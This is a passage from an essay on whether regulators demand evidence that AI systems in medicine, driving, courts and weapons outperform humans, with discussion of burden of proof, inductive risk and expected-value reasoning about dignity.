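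### Audits of authorised devices

The evidence for IDx-DR was unusually good. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined public FDA records for the 903 AI devices listed by August 2024. Of these, 97.1 per cent came through the 510(k) route and 2.4 per cent through the De Novo route. Just over half of the devices had a reported study of clinical performance, and a quarter were recorded as having none. Of the 505 reported studies, 193 used existing data, 41 followed new patients without randomising them and 12 were randomised. The design of the other 259 wasn't given.

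By the same date, manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the recalled devices with the rest.

| Clinical study in the FDA record | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6 |
| None conducted | 218 | 17 | 7.8 |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 | 7.2 |

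Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled, but the missing study may not be the reason. Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent for software alone, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. After adjusting for hardware and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no safety reports had a 4.9 per cent chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7 per cent with one. The uncertainty around both estimates was much larger than the difference between them.

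Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a stronger link between missing validation and recalls. They counted recalls differently and found 182 among 60 of 950 devices. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation, after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the year of clearance, but not for hardware. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the 182 recalls. Of all the recalls, 43 per cent came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This suggests the review misses some faults that early use reveals.

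However, recalls are a crude measure of accuracy. A company recalls a product after somebody notices a fault, and a program could miss one cancer in five without anyone noticing.

Evidence about patients' health is far scarcer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the devices authorised by December 2025 to a registered trial. In 28 of those trials, the main outcome was accuracy or another stand-in for health. Three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. The researchers found trials mainly through registrations cited in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed some that began after clearance. Even if they missed nine out of ten trials, only about 2 per cent of the devices would have been tested on outcomes that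 matter directly to patients.

### The FDA's rules in late 2026

The FDA's main guidance on what evidence to submit for AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is a draft from January 2025, and its recommendations are not binding. Finishing it and drafting guidance on generative AI are both priorities for the fiscal year beginning October 2026, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The Congressional Research Service reports that the agency did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device by June 2026.

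In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt certain radiology software from 510(k) review. The agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limitations of monitoring after devices are released, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, quotes the FDA's warning in its decision letter that holding a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in developing such devices.

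The agency seemed more hopeful about monitoring four months later, in August, when it published a discussion paper on generative AI. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper doesn't propose a separate standard of evidence, but the FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for robust monitoring afterwards. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. A pilot programme called TEMPO already lets some companies collect data from real use without premarket authorisation. MedTech Dive gives the example of Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

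The discussion paper also considers assessing generative AI somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* explains that developers would run benchmark tests on the finished product, not just the underlying model, and then confirm the results in clinical use. A licensing examination requires candidates to reach a fixed pass mark, not to outperform practising doctors. But if doctors took the same tests as the AI under the same conditions, their scores would provide a human baseline, which few medical devices now have.

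### Driving in Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them.

The first aim resembles non-inferiority, but the Act sets no margin and doesn't specify how safe a careful and competent driver is. Regulators will have to estimate that, and their estimate could decide whether a vehicle passes. The second aim is a superiority claim about traffic as a whole. A vehicle that is less safe than careful drivers could meet the second aim but not the first if it replaced enough dangerous drivers.

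The government called for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The Act also requires ministers to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to publish an annual report, so Britain should eventually have official data to test both aims.

The United States has no federal approval process that requires a company to show how well its software drives. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes and airbags. Federal regulators require reports of certain crashes and can investigate defects and order recalls. States decide who may operate on their roads. California, for example, requires permits, and its rules have asked companies to certify that they consider their vehicles safe based on their own tests. None of these rules requires a company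 to show that its cars are safer than human drivers.

### Courts and public services

American courts can adopt a risk score on even less evidence. No federal agency approves these scores, and state rules differ. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if the report on the defendant carried written warnings. One of these warnings was that nobody had yet completed a study validating the tool for Wisconsin's population.

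California went further with a 2019 law that requires agencies using a pretrial risk assessment to validate it at least every three years and publish information about it. This validation shows whether people with higher scores miss court or reoffend more often, and whether the score works equally well for different groups, but not whether judges would have predicted better without it. In Dane County, researchers could compare the Public Safety Assessment with a judge only because they had arranged a randomised trial, which no law required.

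A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards, but sets no minimum accuracy. High-impact AI includes systems that help decide who receives a public benefit.

The European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk certain systems that help judges interpret facts and law, help police assess the risk that somebody will reoffend, or help officials decide who qualifies for public benefits. Under Article 15, such a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout its life. The provider must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Other articles require risk management, human oversight and monitoring after release. For most of these uses, providers check their own compliance.

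These duties were due to start in August 2026. Under a postponement the European Commission proposed in November 2025, they start by 2 December 2027 for uses such as courts and benefits, and by 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

A provider could comply with Article 15 by reporting that its system is right in 80 per cent of cases, if that level of accuracy is appropriate to the system's purpose. To tell whether the system is more accurate than its judges, a court would also need to know how often the judges are right in the same cases, which the Act doesn't require anyone to measure.

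### Weapons

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The main international rule on reviewing new weapons is Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A state that has joined the protocol must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. A weapon that its users can't direct at a specific military target would fail, so reviewers need some evidence of accuracy. But the article sets no maximum error rate or testing method and doesn't require a comparison with soldiers, so a lawful weapon can be less accurate than a soldier.

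The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, also requires that autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must check that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and must test it again after significant changes. Senior officials must approve some types before development and again before use, though the department can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

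The directive requires testing against an adaptive enemy, a demanding standard that nothing in the civilian rules quite matches. But testers check only whether the weapon does what its designers and commanders intended. They don't have to test soldiers in the same scenarios, so a weapon could pass without anyone learning whether it kills fewer civilians than soldiers would. The directive also covers weapons, so its tests don't clearly apply to Project Maven, which only proposes targets.

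Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in an April 2026 policy paper that Congress should require proof of robustness and verification before the Pentagon awards a contract for an AI system. The developer would also have to document how it tested the system, whether the training data were representative and how the system is known to fail. These requirements would expose some of the weaknesses that have lowered Maven's accuracy in unfamiliar terrain. Like the directive, the proposed standards don't include a human baseline, so meeting them wouldn't show that a system decides better than people do.

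International rules are further off. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to the report, experts have two years to draft the text, and governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

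### Which rules would prove superiority?

| Regime | Comparator | Outcome | Study design | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, 510(k) | Earlier device | Safety and performance, often diagnostic accuracy | Varies; often stored cases | Reports of harm, recalls |
| FDA, De Novo (IDx-DR) | Fixed targets | Agreement with expert readers | New patients, no human arm | Reports of harm, recalls |
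| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Careful and competent drivers; roads without the vehicles | Road safety | Not yet settled | Annual government report |
| US federal rules on driving | None for driving skill | Compliance with vehicle standards | Manufacturer's own certification | Crash reports, recalls |
| US courts | Usually none | Missed court dates, new arrests | Validation on past cases, in some states | Repeat validation, in some states |
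| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None | Accuracy measure that the provider declares | Provider's own tests | Provider's own monitoring |
| Article 36 | International law | Lawfulness | Each state decides | None specified |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Intended performance | Reliable function, few unintended attacks | Realistic tests with countermeasures | New tests after significant changes |

Only the British rules compare machines with humans, and only their second aim requires the machines to improve safety. Meeting that aim would prove a claim of superiority if the government compared injuries and deaths with a sound estimate of how many would have occurred without the vehicles. Meeting the first aim would show that the vehicles were about as safe as a good driver, which would be strong evidence that they were safer than the average driver. Complying with any of the other rules would not,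 by itself, show how a machine compares with humans.

Yet the best evidence that an algorithm outperforms humans in any of these fields, Waymo's crash record, comes from the United States, where federal regulators did not require such proof before release. Researchers could compare Waymo with human drivers because the company publishes its mileage in addition to the compulsory crash reports. The FDA also collects reports of harm, but without counts of how many patients each device has assessed and how many errors doctors make on similar patients, nobody can use those reports to compare devices with doctors. Regulators could close much of this gap by requiring companies to report how often their systems are used as well as how often they fail. Researchers could then also compare Waymo's competitors with human drivers.

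## Who must prove the claim, and to what standard?

Regulators rarely require proof that a machine is better than the people it would replace. Whether they should depends partly on what ought to happen when the evidence is inconclusive. The side with the *burden of proof* loses if the evidence falls short of the *standard of proof*, which is how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose a trial finds that a machine makes slightly fewer errors than doctors, but the trial is too small to rule out that it makes slightly more. The hospital keeps its doctors if the machine's supporters have the burden of proof, and adopts the machine if its opponents have it.

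The standard of proof alone can decide a case. In *In re Winship*, which reached the US Supreme Court in 1970, a juvenile court judge thought a boy had probably stolen $112 from a pocketbook but was not convinced beyond a reasonable doubt. Justice Harlan wrote that the choice between such standards reflects how society compares the harm of the two possible mistakes. Criminal courts require more than probable guilt because they consider convicting an innocent person much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

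### Zając's division of the burden

*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (Zając, 2024) divides the burden between the two sides. Permissivists, who oppose a universal ban on autonomous weapons, must show that each specific design can comply with the law of war, using tests that realistically reproduce the conditions of use. Zając is a permissivist but accepts that his side has not yet done this, especially for the harder environments. He suspects that many designs based on machine learning will fail. He argues that military need does not excuse failure, because the law of war already takes that need into account.

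One counterexample is enough to refute the claim, made by many ban advocates, that no autonomous weapon could ever comply with the laws of war. Zając offers an unmanned fighter that attacks only aircraft inside a zone closed to civilian flights. Everyone aboard an enemy aircraft there is a lawful target, and aircrew fighting at long range can surrender only by bailing out.

Zając puts a heavy burden on people who make any other argument for a ban. Governments have a duty to protect their citizens, and Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea would have to accept danger if they gave up a powerful weapon. Ban advocates must therefore appeal to values as widely shared as national defence, and to criteria that people also apply to other weapons. He takes the risk to nuclear stability seriously but thinks it would justify banning only some types of weapon. He rejects the dignity objection because its supporters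 haven't specified which duty to an enemy combatant a machine would breach by attacking lawfully.

A rival view is that whoever imposes a new risk must justify it. An army that sends an untested weapon into a town puts the people there at risk, so the army has the burden of proof. Zając agrees about specific weapons, but he applies the same principle to a ban, which would put the citizens of threatened countries at risk. If both using and banning a weapon put people at risk, the principle doesn't settle who has the burden. People who think killing needs a stronger justification than failing to prevent a killing will still put the heavier burden on the army.

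A weak point in Zając's argument is his assumption that the weapons would bring a large military advantage. He concedes that their value is "somewhat speculative" but says the debate would be pointless without the assumption. Yet if permissivists must prove compliance design by design, it seems fair to ask them to prove the advantage in the same way before it counts against a ban. His demand for criteria that apply to all weapons also puts the dignity objection at a disadvantage, because that objection concerns something other weapons don't do.

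Even if Zając is right about the burden of proof, meeting it would not establish the trade-off argument, because a weapon can comply with the law and still kill more civilians than soldiers would. The philosopher Erich Riesen doesn't need to show that machines are superior either. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA, he argues that autonomous weapons would spare soldiers death, trauma and guilt, and that they need only comply with the laws of war as well as the average human-controlled system, such as a drone. Anyone who says that refusing the machines leads to more civilian deaths has more to prove than Zając or Riesen.

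### How bad would each mistake be?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that how much evidence we need to accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

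Rudner considered the objection that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether that is probable enough. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey (1956) defended the opposing view, that scientists neither accept nor reject hypotheses. The dispute hardly matters for a hospital or an army, because somebody there has to decide whether to use the machine.

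In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) showed that scientists also make such judgements long before the final decision. Her example is a 1978 study of whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. On the third occasion, at the request of the paper industry, seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote, and the state of Maine later relaxed its rules. If a pathologist treats every doubtful growth as harmless, the public may be exposed to a dangerous chemical. Treating them all as cancer could impose needless costs on industry.

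The IIHS researchers faced a similar choice when they judged which of Waymo's crashes people would have reported to the police. They counted doubtful cases against Waymo, which is the right choice if wrongly trusting the machine is worse than wrongly distrusting it.

A decision on a superiority claim can go wrong in two ways, by adopting a machine that is worse than the humans or by refusing one that is better. Suppose regulators test 200 machines. Compared with doctors, half would save 10 lives a year and half would cause 10 more deaths. A small trial estimates each machine's effect with a standard error of 10 lives, and a trial four times as large has a standard error of 5.

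| Trial and rule | Worse machines adopted (of 100) | Better machines refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Small trial, adopt if the estimate is above zero | 16 | 16 |
| Small trial, adopt if the estimate is above 10 lives saved | 2 | 50 |
| Large trial, adopt if the estimate is above zero | 2 | 2 |

The stricter rule prevents 14 bad adoptions but refuses 34 more good machines. For a small trial, it is the better rule only if adopting a bad machine is at least about two and a half times as bad as refusing a good one. Douglas points out that only a better study reduces both kinds of error, and better studies cost money. One two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

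Adopting a faulty machine could be worse than rejecting a good one, even if each mistake leads to 10 deaths a year. The faulty machine may be hard to remove, or its errors may all fall on the same people. But wrongly rejecting a machine is harder to notice, because nobody can identify the patients it would have saved. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that an assessor justify the evidence required based on the claim, how severe errors are, who suffers them, whether the decision is reversible, and what the alternatives are. By that test, software that only changes the order in which radiologists read scans needs much less evidence than software that discharges patients.

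### How reliable must a weapon be?

Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, set out three possible standards for a machine that has to recognise when enemy soldiers are surrendering. The machine could be required to match how soldiers actually perform, to match how they would perform if they took every reasonable care, or to be close to perfect. If soldiers wrongly fire on 8 of every 100 people who surrender, and careful soldiers on 3, a machine that fires on 5 meets the first standard but not the second. Sparrow left the choice open, but thought that people who judge weapons by their consequences should choose the first standard and that those who emphasise duties and rights should choose at least the second. The trade-off argument requires only the first, because replacing the soldiers would then save lives.

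Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defended autonomous weapons without simply adding up lives. They started from the engineering idea of a *tolerance level*, which is how reliable something such as a bridge ought to be, given its cost, its value and who would suffer if it failed. If a properly built bridge collapses in a flood that occurs once in 300 years, nobody is to blame. They argued that a weapon's tolerance level could likewise permit some mistaken killings of civilians, provided that the weapon puts the other side's civilians at less risk than an all-human army would and that the risk is as low as technology allows.

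One objection is that the army is protecting its own soldiers by exposing the civilians to a risk they never agreed to. Simpson and Müller answered with policies for a population of 20 million. The first three rows of the table come from an example by the philosopher James Lenman, and Simpson and Müller added the last.

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
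| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Move risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| Reduce everyone's risk unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |

Moving risk onto a minority leads to fewer deaths than reducing everyone's risk equally, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die in order to make the others safer. An equal reduction is easier to defend because it makes everybody safer. Simpson and Müller argued that a sufficiently accurate weapon would be like an equal reduction, since it would remove the risk to one side's soldiers and reduce the risk to the other side's civilians. They compared it to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers are less likely to drown than they were without it.

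On this view, the weapon may be used only if the superiority claim holds, and an average is not enough to prove it. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 10 people in each of two towns of equal size, while a machine would kill 2 in one and 14 in the other. Deaths fall from 20 to 16, but the people of the second town are worse off, like Lenman's minority. The baseline must also reflect what would have happened without the machine. If having the machine leads an army to attack a town it would otherwise have left alone, the townspeople are not safer, however accurate the machine is. Simpson and Müller acknowledged that such weapons might make war too likely, and did not claim to have answered every objection.

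They did answer the dignity objection, by predicting that being killed by a robot will stop seeming disrespectful as robots become familiar, as happened with artillery. People's reactions may change that way, but getting used to a practice doesn't show that it was never wrong.

### The case against favouring the status quo

Putting the burden of proof on the machine's supporters favours the humans who decide now, who were never tested to the same standard. Judges didn't have to show in a test that they could predict who would miss court. Researchers found that at least a fifth of New York's busiest judges were making clear mistakes. If algorithms already decided bail and somebody proposed replacing them with those judges, we would presumably want evidence first. Heller makes a similar point about war in *The Fetishization of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, saying that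 his case doesn't depend on machines reaching any fixed level of compliance with the law.

People can also die while regulators wait for evidence. The Swedish breast screening trial took about five years to report interval cancers. If a machine would prevent 100 deaths a year, waiting that long for a result would lead to about 500 preventable deaths.

This is a strong argument against demanding near-certainty, but a weaker one for putting the burden of proof on the sceptics, because delay causes the 500 deaths only if the claim is true. If the machine is worse than the humans, the same delay saves lives.

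Defenders of the status quo can add that waiting keeps options open. A hospital that waits can still adopt the machine next year, whereas one that adopts it may lose the skills it would need to go back. The fall in adenoma detection among doctors who had become used to AI suggests this risk but doesn't prove it. Deaths during the delay can't be reversed either, so this is mainly a reason to adopt machines gradually and keep some staff in practice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), which concerns AI products that people use repeatedly for advice or companionship, similarly recommends matching the evidence to the claim and the likely harm, and testing reversible safeguards while stronger evidence develops.

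Accountability is another reason for caution, though it doesn't bear on whether autonomous weapons make more errors than soldiers do. In 2007 Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime by an autonomous weapon, because its designers couldn't predict the act, its commander didn't order it and nobody can punish a machine. Simpson and Müller replied that whoever deploys a machine that isn't fully competent is responsible for its killings, just as a warlord who arms children is responsible for theirs. Riesen sees an advantage in moving blame from young soldiers to the many people who design, test and regulate the weapon. But if hundreds of people share the blame, each may check the weapon less carefully. A government could reduce that risk by naming in advance who will answer for errors and who will compensate the victims.

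The best reason to ask supporters for evidence first is that they often profit from the claim and hold the data needed to test it. Zając expects arms makers and armed forces to press for easier tests if their weapons fail. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to AI agents, warns that a company could choose a measure of loss or a margin that favours approval, and recommends declaring both before anyone sees the results. Doctors and judges have interests too, including their jobs and authority, so their doubts deserve the same scrutiny.

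*A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) describes a distinction in legal theory between the *burden of persuasion*, the duty to prove a point in order to win, and the *burden of production*, the duty to supply enough evidence for the case to be considered. A regulator could apply this distinction by making every developer publish its system's errors and how often the system is used, even where the regulator lets the system operate while doubts remain. Hospitals and courts could have the same duty to publish data on human decisions, which would make the human baseline easier to measure.

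### Testing on people

Some of the evidence can come only from using the machine. The philosopher Nathan Wood points out in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024) that even a rifle's reliability depends on where it is used and who maintains it. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a laboratory, and less often if a trained marine keeps it clean. He concludes that we should compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones, in the conditions where they will fight.

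The value of the evidence doesn't by itself justify collecting it. Douglas notes that experimenting on people without their consent is wrong because of what it does to them, even if the results are accurate. In medicine, a trial of an autonomous system is easiest to justify when experts genuinely disagree about whether it would do better than the usual care. Emanuel and Wachter, for example, disagree about AI working alone. Before the trial, researchers should learn what they can from stored cases and from running the system without using its output in care. The trial should be large enough to answer the question, and an independent committee should be able to stop it if one group is doing much worse. Patients should know what they are agreeing to and be free to refuse without losing their ordinary care.

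Consent is harder to get outside medicine. A defendant might agree to join a trial that releases some people whom judges would detain, but the possible victims can't consent because nobody knows who they are. Driverless cars pose a risk to pedestrians, who, unlike passengers, haven't chosen to take it. Simpson and Müller illustrate this with a world like *The Wind in the Willows*, in which only Toads own cars and the Moles, Rats and Badgers always walk. Governments can make driverless-car trials more acceptable by limiting where the cars go, starting with a safety driver on board and stopping the trial if crashes rise.

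An army can't ask the civilians in a town whether they would prefer machines to soldiers without warning the enemy that it is coming. The civilians often can't leave, and they have little reason to trust answers from the side attacking them. Simpson and Müller would reply that people can reasonably be expected to accept a weapon that makes them safer. But someone must first establish that the weapon does make them safer, and the most direct way to find out is to use it around them.

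Before sending an autonomous weapon into a town, an army can gather some evidence of whether it would put civilians at less risk than soldiers would. It can stage encounters with actors, run the weapon alongside soldiers without letting it fire, and use it first in the air or under water, where civilians are rare. But success against submarines reveals little about how the weapon would perform in a crowded street, and an enemy has no reason to adapt to a weapon that never fires, so those trials can't show how it would adapt. Simpson and Müller want governments to license these weapons only after thorough testing. If the safer tests leave the comparison with soldiers unclear, sending the weapon into a town to find out would be an experiment on people who never agreed to take part.

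## How should doubt about the claim change the moral comparison?

A hospital, court or army often has to choose between humans and a machine before anyone has shown which makes fewer fatal errors. The moral comparison then has to include how likely the machine is to save the lives it is claimed to save, and how many lives would be lost by using it if the claim were false. People usually present the trade-off argument as a choice between dignity and a known number of lives, which leaves out both.

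### Expected deaths

Suppose human deciders cause 100 wrongful deaths a year. A machine that replaced them would cause 80 if the superiority claim is true and 120 if it is false. Let *p* be the decision-maker's *credence* in the claim, the probability they assign to it given the available evidence.

1. The machine's expected deaths are 80*p* + 120(1 − *p*), which comes to 120 − 40*p*.
2. The expected saving is 100 minus that figure, or 40*p* − 20.
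3. At a credence of 0.6, the machine would cause 96 expected deaths, so the expected saving is 4 lives a year.
4. Suppose that having a machine decide is a wrong as serious as 10 deaths a year. Adoption is then justified only if 40*p* − 20 is more than 10, which requires a credence above 0.75.

| Credence in the claim | Expected lives saved a year | After subtracting 10 for dignity |
|---|---|---|
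| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 4 | −6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.4 | −4 | −14 |

If someone is 60 per cent sure that a machine would save 20 lives a year, and it would cause 20 extra deaths a year if the claim is false, then using it would save an expected 4 lives a year (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20). Saying that refusing the machine leads to 20 deaths a year therefore overstates the expected loss by a factor of five.

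The result depends just as much on how bad the machine would be if the claim were false. If there would then be 100 deaths, the same as with humans, the expected number of lives saved at a credence of 0.6 would be 12, and adoption would be justified at any credence above 0.5. Anyone who uses the trade-off argument therefore needs to estimate both how likely the claim is to be true and how bad the machine would be if it were false. Supporters of a machine rarely offer the second estimate.

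### What better evidence would be worth

At a credence of 0.6, with dignity counted as 10 deaths, the better choice is to keep the humans. Suppose a perfect study could settle the question first. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would find the claim true, in which case the decision-maker would adopt the machine and gain 20 − 10 = 10. Otherwise they would keep the humans and gain nothing. The study is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 *death-equivalents* a year, where one death-equivalent is a harm as bad as one death.

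Real studies are sometimes wrong. If a study gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, it has a 48 per cent chance of correctly leading to adoption, which gains 10, and an 8 per cent chance of wrongly leading to adoption, which loses 20 lives and adds the dignity wrong, for a total loss of 30. Its value is 4.8 − 2.4 = 2.4 a year, less than half that of a perfect study. That value lasts only until a software update makes the finding out of date.

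People who give dignity no weight should want the study too. At a credence of 0.6, they would adopt the machine straight away and expect to save 4 lives a year. With a perfect study they would expect to save 0.6 × 20 = 12, so the study raises the expected number by 8 a year. But while they wait for it, they forgo the 4 lives a year they would expect to save by adopting the machine now. Somebody who counts dignity as 10 deaths loses nothing by waiting, because they wouldn't have adopted the machine yet anyway.

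Evidence has this kind of value only if it could change the decision. If the dignity wrong is as bad as 25 deaths a year, even proof that the machine saves 20 lives a year wouldn't justify adopting it, so the study would have no such value.

### Can a number stand for dignity?

Kant held that other things may have a price but rational beings have dignity. A Kantian might therefore object that setting the dignity wrong equal to 10 deaths puts a price on dignity, which the idea of dignity was meant to prevent. But the people who die because of a decider's errors have dignity too. Both options fail people, so a Kantian can't settle the comparison by treating one group as though they had only a price.

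Using the number also commits us to less than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that expected utility theory, the standard method of weighting each outcome by its probability, can describe which acts are permissible without explaining why they are. On this reading, the 10 means only that a person would refuse a machine certain to save 9 lives a year and accept one certain to save 11. A person with settled views about such choices has a number, even if they never think of dignity as a quantity, unless they would refuse the machine however many lives it saved. The model doesn't describe that view.

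*Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty* proposes an approach meant to stay closer to Kant. Its notion of "morally insignificant risk" would let people accept a material benefit that carries some risk to dignity. This helps with everyday choices such as driving, but it is less useful here because, if the dignity objection is right, a machine that decides who dies is certain to wrong people every time it does so.

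If the machine wrongs everyone whose case it decides, the total wrong doesn't depend on its accuracy. A bail algorithm that decides 100,000 cases would wrong 100,000 people, and if those wrongs together were as bad as 10 deaths, each would be as bad as one ten-thousandth of a death. If the machine wrongs only the people it kills by mistake, a less accurate machine wrongs more people. Counting each of those wrongs as an eighth of a death gives 10 death-equivalents if the claim is true and 15 if it is false, and the credence needed in the claim rises slightly, from 0.75 to 0.78. Heyns and others object to machines killing lawful targets as well as civilians, so counting everyone is closer to what they mean.

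### If a machine may never decide

Some people hold that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong however many lives it would save, which makes its accuracy irrelevant. An army that accepts this absolute view can't reply that its soldiers violate dignity more often than the machine would, because philosophers who believe in such constraints generally think a person must not break one even to prevent others from breaking it several times.

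The trade-off argument therefore can't refute absolutists. It can only show how many lives their view would be expected to lose, and doubt about the claim lowers that number. At a credence of 0.6, keeping the humans loses an expected 4 lives a year instead of 20, which many people would find easier to accept.

Absolutists still need a theory of risk, because it is often unclear whether a machine is the one deciding. People could reasonably disagree about whether an officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets made the decision or only watched it being made. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply an absolute rule when it is uncertain whether an act would break it:

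- *Accept no risk.* This rules out almost everything, since nearly any act has some chance of breaking the rule. An army could not use software even to sort photographs, in case an analyst came to rely on it.
- *Apply the rule only when certain.* Almost nothing is certain, so the rule would almost never apply.
- *Set a threshold.* The rule applies only if the probability of breaking it is above some level, such as 10 per cent.

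Jackson and Smith (2006) found a problem with the threshold in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each skier only by shooting them. Your moral rule lets you kill deliberate attackers but never people who endanger others unknowingly, and you can't tell which these skiers are.

Suppose that each skier has an 8 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other, and that the threshold is 10 per cent. The threshold allows each shot when judged separately, but not both when judged together, because the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 per cent. It would therefore forbid killing both skiers with one bullet while allowing two separate shots, which seems absurd. The risk adds up in the same way across military decisions. If there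 is an 8 per cent chance that the machine really decided any given strike, there is a 57 per cent chance that it decided at least one of ten.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied that the threshold should apply to each person separately. Neither skier faces more than an 8 per cent risk of being wronged, so you may shoot both. This suits the dignity objection, which is about the wrong done to the individual the machine judges. But Huemer pointed out that the same person can face many small risks, as a defendant might over several hearings. He also noted that this approach permits exposing a crowd to a risk just below the threshold but forbids exposing one person to a risk just above it. With a threshold of 10 per cent, an army could expose 1,000 people to a 9 per cent risk and expect to wrong 90 of them, but could not expose one person to an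 11 per cent risk.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends a threshold derived from a principle that is hard to reject. In his example, you have tickets to a game this afternoon but may have promised to help a friend paint her house then. For an absolutist, keeping a promise is the best outcome and breaking one is the worst. Going to the game having promised nothing ranks second, and painting having promised nothing ranks third. If the chance that you promised is 50 per cent, painting gives you an equal chance of the best and third-best outcomes, while the game gives you an equal chance of the second-best and worst. Whichever outcome you set as your minimum, painting is at least as likely to meet it. Below 50 per cent this is no longer true, because the game is more likely to reach at least the second-best outcome.

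The threshold is no longer arbitrary, but it is so lenient that a judge could punish a defendant who had a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. Tarsney allows that absolutists may have other reasons for a stricter limit. He deals with the skiers by counting the single bullet as two choices, since the shooter could have spared either one. If the shooter can only hit both or neither, there is just one choice, and the threshold forbids the shot. Tarsney accepts this odd result as a drawback of his view.

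Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, answer the critics with expected utility theory itself, by putting a ceiling on the value of lesser goods. Suppose that saving lives can never be worth more than 100 points in total, however many people are saved, and that killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Nobody may then do something that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a person may take a risk of up to 10 per cent of killing one if enough lives depend on it. The drawback is that once the total is close to 100, saving another thousand people adds almost nothing.

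These replies matter for systems such as Lavender and Maven, in which a person formally approves each strike. When a weapon chooses and attacks a target without supervision, there is little doubt that the machine has decided, and absolutists can condemn it without a theory of risk.

### If enough lives can override the wrong

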